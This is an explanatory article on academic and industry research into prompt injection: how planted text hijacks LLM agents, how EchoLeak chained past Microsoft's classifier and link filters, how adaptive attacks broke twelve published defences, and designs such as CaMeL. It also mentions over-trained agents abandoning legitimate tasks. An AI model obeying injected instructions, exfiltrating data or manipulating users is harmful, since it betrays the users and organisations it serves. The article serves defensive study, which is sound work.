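# Academic security researchers on whether prompt injection can be defended against

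## How text an AI reads can take over what it does

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. An attacker gets text into the model's input that makes the model depart from what its user or developer asked. The text can sit in an email, a web page or a comment in a piece of code. The term dates from 2022. The attack has become more dangerous since then because developers now connect models to mailboxes, files and browsers, so an attacker can make a model take actions as well as produce text. How far anyone can defend against the attack depends first on how a model receives its input.

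### One stream of tokens

A chat assistant works from text that comes from several sources. The developer writes standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user types a request. The software around the model may then add material from elsewhere, such as search results, documents or emails. These look separate on a screen, but before the model processes them, the software joins them into one long sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which models handle text. It also inserts special tokens to mark where each speaker's part begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who use the company's model software, says that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens" and that all the model does is continue it.

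The markers indicate how much authority each passage has: a system prompt should outrank a user, and a web page should inform the model without commanding it. Developers train models on examples to respect this order, but no separate mechanism enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well this training works. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect the trace that each marker leaves in a model's internal activity. Then they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with every marker removed and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words, so style mattered far more than the markers. Anyone can write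 in any style, even though only the developer's software places the markers. Confusion about who was speaking also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least confusion and 70% of the time where they found the most.

### From text to action

A model only outputs text, so it needs other software to take actions. To build an agent, a developer describes tools in the prompt, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that sends a message. The model can then request a tool by writing its name and input values in an agreed format. An ordinary program picks out the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the token stream and calls the model again. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and notes that it exposes agents to the attacks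 that work on models, with worse consequences.

Suppose a user asks such an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The model requests the unread messages, and the program pastes a dozen of them into the stream. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth is from a stranger and includes a passage, perhaps in white type on a white background, phrased as an order to find private messages and forward them to an outside address. The stream now holds requests from both the user and the stranger. If the model's training works, it summarises the twelfth email like the others. If not, it produces a request to search the mailbox, and then a request to send what it found to the stranger. The program carries out both because they are correctly formed and the user gave the assistant permission to send mail. The stranger never had to steal a password or get access to the assistant. Finally the model writes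 the summary, which may be all the user ever sees.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants the text in material that the system retrieves. The user is usually the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the text, for instance to make a customer-service bot reveal its system prompt. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, typically to get content it would otherwise refuse to produce. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks", while Willison (2024), the software developer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. The distinction matters because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to protect an inbox, where a request to forward an email is harmless if it comes from the user but not if it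 comes from an attacker.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can rewrite the command and read or alter the entire database. The remedy is the prepared statement, or parameterised query. The program first sends the database engine a command with blanks in it, and the engine works out the command's structure. The program then sends the visitor's text separately to fill a blank. Because the structure is already fixed, the engine treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

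A language model has no equivalent of that first step. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only ever predicts the "next token". A developer can label a passage as data, but the model's response to the label is a learned tendency, not an enforced rule. A database can also store a visitor's text without interpreting it, whereas an assistant that summarises an email has to let the email's meaning shape its output and could not do its job if the text were completely sealed off.

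David C prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into misusing them. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to look for another use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He is worried partly because of the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk.

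*ASIDE*, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), tries to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and normally a word gets the same list whether it appears in a command or in a document. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the numbers of every token that the surrounding software has labelled as data, so the difference is present from the model's first layer onward. The researchers fine-tuned several fairly small models this way, without training them against attacks. On a benchmark of injections hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, which used a different style of attack, it fell only from 45% to 36%. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a prepared statement does. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being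 Fooled*, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, similarly says that models in general have become better at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, which dropped earlier work's assumption that the attacker was the person typing. Their central claim is that because a language model follows instructions written in plain language, processing the text an application retrieves for it is analogous to running untrusted code. The comparison is to "arbitrary code execution", one of the worst outcomes in computer security, in which an attacker can run any program they like on someone else's machine.

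They described four ways of delivering the text. Passive delivery means leaving it where a system will retrieve it, such as on a web page pushed up the search rankings or in a public code repository. Active delivery means sending it, most obviously by email. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks people into entering it themselves, perhaps by slipping extra words into a passage that they copy from a website and paste into a chatbot. Hidden delivery means disguising the text by encoding it, putting it inside an image, or using a short injection that makes the model fetch a longer one. It is more an addition to the other three methods than a separate one.

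The researchers built mock assistants on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a memory, all of which returned prepared content. They also attacked two real products, GitHub Copilot and Bing Chat. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. For Bing Chat, the researchers put the attack text in invisible comments on locally stored pages so that the public wouldn't encounter it.

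The paper sorts the threats into six classes, and the demonstrations give a fair idea of each:

- **Information gathering.** Bing Chat, under an injected order to learn the user's name, steered a conversation about the weather round to the user's job as a journalist. Once it had the name, it pressed the user to follow a link that could carry the name to the attacker.
- **Fraud.** Bing Chat announced that the user had won a gift card and needed to verify an account to claim it.
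- **Malware.** A mock email assistant read an infected message, looked up the user's contacts and sent the message on, as a computer worm would.
- **Intrusion.** One mock assistant collected fresh orders from the attacker's simulated server. Another saved part of the injection to its memory, and after a reset the attack took hold again as soon as the user asked about the previous conversation.
- **Manipulated content.** Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In a separate test it shunned *The New York Times* as a source and ran searches for material to justify doing so.
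- **Availability.** Injected text set Bing Chat a long background task, and it often timed out without answering anything.

The attack on code completion, which the researchers classified as intrusion, was the weakest. It worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

All of this shows that the attacks were possible, but not how often they worked, since Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. They explained that a rate is hard to define in a live conversation, where the outcome depends on what the user asks and on how convincing the model stays over several turns. They did say that many injections worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The paper covers products from 2023, so its transcripts are not a reliable guide to how a current model would respond. Its account of the threats has held up better, and NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes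 many of the same attacks.

The researchers doubted that prompt injection could be fully prevented. They compared training models on human feedback to whack-a-mole, with each fix followed by a new attack. A filter meant to remove instructions from retrieved text might miss disguised ones if it was too simple, or obey them if it was clever enough to understand them. A supervising model that never saw the retrieved text might catch a scam but would struggle to notice a false summary. Looking for unusual patterns in a model's internal processing seemed promising to them, but they still found it "hard to imagine a foolproof solution". All these ideas rely on recognising or resisting the attack. The paper's discussion of mitigations does not consider limiting what a fooled model can do.

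### EchoLeak, a case from a deployed product

Greshake and colleagues could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files, because they had no access to it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let a single email make Copilot leak confidential information. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

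The attackers' email got past Microsoft's classifier, which screened incoming text for injections, because it read like an ordinary business request to a human colleague. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, the system retrieved the email along with internal documents, and Copilot wrote an answer containing a web address with confidential details in it. A filter meant to remove outside links from answers missed one way of formatting them. Because the address pointed to an image, the employee's software tried to load it without a click. A final rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attackers got around it by passing the request through an approved Microsoft service.

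Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on June 11 in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The company rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak showed that data could be stolen through a live product, but Microsoft knew of no case in which anyone had used the flaw against customers. The claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind depends on the fact that it needed no click from the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which an email caused the assistant to gather private data into a link that the user then had to follow.

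The link filter and the list of approved sites failed because they had specific holes, which engineers could find and close. The classifier had to judge wording, which an attacker can always change. Reddy and Gujral also mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from drawing on outside emails in certain contexts. That removes the attacker's way in, but the assistant may then ignore relevant mail.

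### Three questions

Arguments about whether prompt injection can be defended against often treat three separate questions as one. One is whether developers can make a model resist injected text. Microsoft's classifier was an attempt to do this, as were most of the twelve published defences that a research team broke in 2025.

Another question is whether a system can stay safe when its model follows injected instructions. In the inbox example, the program that sends the mail could refuse any address the user had not supplied, regardless of the model's output. The model might still follow the instructions in the stranger's text, but the private messages would stay in the inbox.

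The same rule would also make the assistant less useful, because it would stop it from answering a new client whose address appears only in the client's email. Abdelnabi, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that this trade-off is general, and that a defender who tightens the rules will end up blocking legitimate requests.

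## Defences that rely on the model to resist, and attacks that adapt to them

Most published defences against prompt injection try to make a model resist injected text, or add a second model to catch it. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had bypassed twelve such defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the twelve were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other organisations. Their paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

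Ten of the twelve defences aim to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, so their failure is less relevant to an assistant that reads email from strangers.

### Four families of defence

Prompting defences change only the words around the untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the input with special delimiters and tells the model to pay more attention to them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved material so that the model still follows it. Developers can add either defence without retraining the model.

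Training defences change the model itself. Meta SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to inputs that contain an injection. In each pair, one response does what the user asked and the other obeys the injected text, and training makes the first more likely. This protects users only if the model also ignores injections it did not see in training.

A detector is a second model that runs before or after the main model, which is left unchanged. PromptGuard, for example, is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. If a detector flags a text, the system returns a standard refusal instead of an answer. The Microsoft classifier that EchoLeak bypassed had a similar role.

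The remaining family of defences depends on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, the instruction to send it probably came from the retrieved text, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

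### How an attack adapts

Developers had mostly tested such defences with static attacks, which are fixed texts written before the defence existed and often taken from a public collection. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to beat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it brings the system to the attacker's goal, selects the most promising, and uses the results to update the method of writing new ones.

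The researchers ran this loop in several ways. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to find which token changes would help. They are still unreliable on text, and the team used them only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model had five rounds in which to write a text, see the response and the score, and try again. It completed 32 of these sessions for each test case, and training then shifted it towards whatever had scored well. The search version used one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to criticise them, and stored the best in a database. People can also run the loop by hand.

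These results assume a strong attacker. Depending on the method, the attacker might have access to everything inside the model, only its outputs and their probabilities, or only its outputs. The reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The search attack on detectors used each detector's verdict and confidence score. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way that good encryption is.

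Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, and security engineers have made similar assumptions since. An attacker who emails a company's assistant may know far less about its defences. But a defence that works only while its design is secret will fail once someone publishes or guesses it.

### What happened to the defences

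The table gives results for automated adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated agent tasks. It also includes the result for static attacks where the study's text reports one.

| Defence | Family | Static attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | about 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Detector | – | above 90% |
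| PIGuard | Detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Secret check | – | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows its design |

Many of the successful injections didn't look like attacks. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task, so reminding the agent of that task did not help. Injections that got past the detectors could read like routine office policy. A classifier strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of harmless mail, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Against MELON, the search at first found, by chance, injections that worked in the normal run but not in the second one. Once the attacking model had read about the design, it quickly learned to write injections that had no effect in the second run.

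The researchers also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took on 40 challenges, which combined different defences, models and AgentDojo tasks, and they beat every one. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and they earned more points for shorter attacks. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. When the team compared people with the search algorithm on a subset of the challenges, the algorithm succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively 100%. A challenge counted as beaten if any one of the hundreds of contestants beat it. That is still a fair standard for a deployed product, which has to withstand everyone who attacks it.

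A separate team had found much the same earlier in 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke all eight defences they attacked, with success rates above 50%.

### The precedent in image recognition

Nasr and colleagues see this as a repeat of what happened with image classifiers. By 2014, researchers had shown that small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, could make a classifier mislabel it. Many defences followed, some published at top conferences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, a lead author on the 2025 study, and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures.

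One approach that did give meaningful protection was to generate new altered pictures throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the model, instead of using a fixed collection. Even then, the model became robust only to the kinds of change used in training. Nasr and colleagues think Meta SecAlign and similar defences failed because they relied on examples prepared in advance.

Language models are harder to test against attack than image models. An algorithm that needs little computation can find a damaging change to a picture better than any person can, so a defender can test an image model rigorously without hiring anyone. In the 2025 contest, people were better than the algorithm at attacking language models, so a model could pass every automated test and still be defeated by a patient human attacker.

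The record in image recognition makes the 2025 result more persuasive, but twelve broken defences don't prove that every defence of this type must fail. The percentages can't be used to rank the twelve, because the researchers used different benchmarks and picked whichever attack they expected to work best against each one. They did not test any design that limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds, such as CaMeL, which five of them had helped to create. They still recommend detectors as one layer among several, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

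### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

OpenAI has since tried something close to the approach that worked for images. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs, which train a model further after its initial training. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026.

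GPT-Red appears to be a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search algorithm. OpenAI recreated scenarios from an earlier public contest, and GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. The scenarios and models differ from those in the 2025 study, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier comparison, but people may no longer be the best attackers. The training seems to have helped the defenders too. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family.

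Training agents on more attacks is not enough by itself to make them resistant. In November 2026, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents retrained on more attacks were easier to hijack. The article was based on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, had built one of the tools, RL-Hammer, to test defences that held up well against static attacks. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 successful attacks, and the other tool, PISmith, produced 7,132.

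He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most effective method succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 (27.5%) against the other. The team had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the three other set-ups they tried. Both copies had been trained on attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that such training leaves a model worse off than no training.

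This is probably because an attack tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, is rewarded for repeating it in new words. A model trained on thousands of these variations may learn to resist only a few tricks. PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, sorts successful attacks by method and gives the attack tool extra reward for finding a new one. Against models trained this way, attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task succeeded in between 0% and 10% of cases. This is far better than the 2025 defences achieved, although the percentages are not directly comparable and, given the field's history, it makes sense to wait for other teams to try to break the new defence.

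Training can also make a model worse at its job. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious will resist attacks very well, but it will also abandon legitimate tasks. When He and colleagues trained one small model to copy prerecorded correct actions, it went from completing 40% of ordinary tasks to about 16%. Li and Zhao (2026) go further in *The Autonomy Tax*, arguing that defence training systematically destroys agents' competence while failing to stop sophisticated attacks. That seems too sweeping, since one model trained with PIPETTE completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (65% against 62%), and OpenAI found no loss of general ability from training with GPT-Red.

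### What a low failure rate means

Developers' own scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of the attacks in one of the company's collections of known attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%. OpenAI later dropped that test because recent models scored too close to the maximum. It now relies on GPT-Red, which succeeded in 3.77% of its indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 99.79% resistance for the company's new top model, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

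Most people use a smaller model than Astra. OpenAI's card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers the versions in the paid and free editions of ChatGPT. Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍's article on the card for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. On these figures Luna did a little worse than the GPT-5.6 model of the same name, which resisted 97.06%.

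OpenAI calculates these scores as the share of all the attacker's queries in the test that failed. If an attacker failed 34 times in some scenario and succeeded on the 35th attempt, the model would score about 97% for that scenario, even though the attacker had obtained the data. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for training, so the scores are mainly evidence that the models resist GPT-Red. They may be weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker that works differently.

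A small failure rate adds up if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was 2.87%, so an attacker making 24 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9713²⁴). At Astra's rate of 0.21%, reaching the same chance would take about 330 attempts, but an attacker can send 330 emails for almost no money.

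Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. Sending the same email 24 times is closer to one attempt than to 24, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. Success rates can also differ widely between scenarios. If the attack always worked in 2.87% of scenarios and never worked in the rest, repetition wouldn't help the attacker. But a capable attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are better. Attackers can also practise in private. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used what it had learned on the real one, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

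Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that the simple formula can be far off. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 99% within 24 tries. The actual figure after 200 tries was nearly 80% without safeguards and above 50% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A single robustness score for a model is therefore of little use in judging a product without knowing what the model is connected to.

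Tests by outsiders are just as mixed. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reported on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed to resist some of them. The contest predated GPT-5.6 and its successors. In a smaller public challenge that Willison described, none of 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 succeeded. Willison concluded that the labs' training makes these attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. OpenAI gives similar advice about its own agents. It argues that developers should also build systems that limit the harm when an attack succeeds, because the most effective attacks now resemble the manipulation of people.

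## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Researchers who build system-level defences assume that some attack will fool the model, so they use ordinary software to limit what the model can do afterwards. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base six designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle applies to what the agent writes as well as the tools it uses, so an answer containing a link that carries private data to an attacker, as in EchoLeak, would violate it.

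The researchers think it unlikely that general-purpose agents, which have powerful tools and take on any task, can meet this standard or offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. They instead ask which useful agents developers can secure today, and each of their designs limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure. They compared the designs by reasoning through ten example applications and did not attack working versions.

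### Limiting the actions in advance

The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as showing a customer a link to their last order. It never sees what the action returns, so text in an email or a web page can't hijack it. A user's own words might still make the model pick the wrong action, but developers can make sure that everything on the list is safe. However, the assistant can do only what its developers thought of. An assistant for finding files would lose most of the benefit of a language model, because someone would have to write every command beforehand.

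Plan-then-execute lets the agent work with untrusted data, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe's address. An attacker's injection in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, because the assistant fixed both before opening the calendar. The injection can still change the body of the email, so the boss may receive a message that the attacker wrote, sent from the user's account.

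This weakness matters more when the user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is to read the email, search the user's recent mail and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, the reply goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that hidden text in the email could make the assistant look for more sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. Even a user who checked the draft might miss it.

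An email assistant loses little usefulness by planning ahead, since the content of a message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the results of a query and decide that it needs another. Even a short plan can be dangerous. An agent that plans to find and move files to tidy a folder has all the tools it needs to move sensitive files to a public network drive.

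The map-reduce pattern limits what a malicious document can affect. If the task is to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each file and can answer only whether the file is an invoice. The agent then collects the matching files and sends them. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly included, but a fake invoice could have done the same, and the file can't make the agent collect other files. The pattern works only for tasks that developers can divide this way. It also discards whatever doesn't fit the permitted answers, so a recruitment tool that reduces each CV to years of experience and a degree would miss everything else about the candidate.

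Context-minimization defends against injections in the user's own request, which the other patterns mostly don't address. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The software has the model turn the request into a database query, then deletes the request, including the instruction, before the model writes its answer. The customer can still influence the query, and the answer can't reflect details that the query left out. Losing those details could be serious in a medical chatbot that keeps only a summary of the patient's symptoms.

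### Willison's two models

In the blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

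If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. It issues a command to summarize $VAR1, so the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to display $VAR2. An injection in the email might make the summary false, but it can't reach the model that has the tools.

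Willison made an exception that lets the privileged model see output that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. The check has to be very strict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely read outside documentation if a quarantined model reduced it to a formal description, with function names limited to 30 characters. In 2025, Willison wondered whether an attacker could fit an instruction into a function name, such as "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which refers to a command that deletes files.

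He also called his own design "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and would give users a worse experience, and a single programming mistake could expose the privileged model to untrusted text. An attacker could also use a false summary to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich later identified another flaw, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In his example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, so someone who can tamper with the notes can make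 it return a different address, and the controller then sends the document to the attacker. The assistant still takes the actions the user wanted in the right order (the control flow), but the attacker has changed the values that go into them (the data flow).

### How CaMeL tracks data

The same researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap. It is the main example of the code-then-execute pattern, in which the model writes a complete computer program for the task before anything reads untrusted data. The privileged model writes the program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. For the request about Bob, a simplified version might be:

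```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes and gives them to the quarantined model, which must return an answer formatted as an email address. The model therefore can't return a paragraph of instructions, but it can still return the attacker's address.

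The interpreter therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, which extends the system. Anything the program derives from a value inherits its origin, so if the notes are untrusted, the address is too, however normal it looks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a mathematical model of agents that includes this design, and prove that changing data with an untrusted label can't affect any value the system treats as trusted.

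Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function written in advance. The policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One policy might allow email to addresses the user already trusts and ask about all others. Another might refuse to send a confidential document to anyone without permission to read it. Either would stop the document from going straight to an unknown attacker. But Bob's real address comes from the same notes and has the same tag, so if Bob is a new contact, the user has to approve his address too. The tags show where an address came from but not whether it is really Bob's.

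Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He was also impressed that it didn't add another AI model to look for attacks, since he counts a detector that misses even 1% of them as a failure.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's creators say that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Someone has to write and update the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start agreeing without reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds such policies hard to get right. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) add that there is no automatic way to derive them, and that people differ in what they are willing to share.

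Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions on a web page, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the page, and reading it would expose the model to any injection there. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning separate from untrusted data.

They also describe an attack called branch steering. A program can include branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. The attacker can't add a branch, but can influence which existing branch the program takes. The team adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click on things, then disguised an advert as a cookie notice so that the agent would click through to the attacker's site. They had left out CaMeL's policies because these are hard to apply to clicks. A policy can detect a request to send an email, but the same click command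 might dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

Choices can leak information too. Suppose a program sends "yes" if a private note mentions a merger and "no" if it doesn't. Neither message contains any of the note's text, but the recipient learns whether it mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a 2026 paper that uses formal definitions to compare designs of this kind, shows that for some programs, tags must follow both the data and the choices that depend on it. A refusal may also reveal private information if an attacker sees the blocked request's contents, but seeing only which tool the system refused to run is harmless.

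CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, which makes some ordinary workplace rules hard to express. For example, a security team might want an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but whether a call breaks that rule depends on what the agent did earlier. CaMeLoT checks the whole program against such rules before running any of it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe programs, and CaMeLoT caught all of them while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL wasn't built to enforce, so the test shows a gap in CaMeL's coverage but doesn't measure how often it fails in practice.

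A more surprising problem appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One queried a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an injection in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's privileged model read the injection and wrote a program that sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

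The team ran this test without policies. A policy that checked only whether the address came from the user would probably have let the email through, because the notification agent had received the attacker's address as part of its user's request. The system had joined instructions and data into one piece of text, the same mistake that makes a single model vulnerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass the two separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool.

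### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and other organisations, extends this approach to agents in general. It argues that developers should treat a model the way an operating system treats an application, as a component that might do anything and must request access to whatever it needs. Separate software, called a reference monitor, should check every request against a policy before anything happens. Making the model resistant to attacks helps, but the system's security shouldn't depend on that resistance.

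The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from the developer's machine and then run ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name on the internet. The instructions had the agent put the keys in that name, so the lookup sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly allowed ping without it. The agent also had access to more commands than its task needed, and nothing tracked where the keys went.

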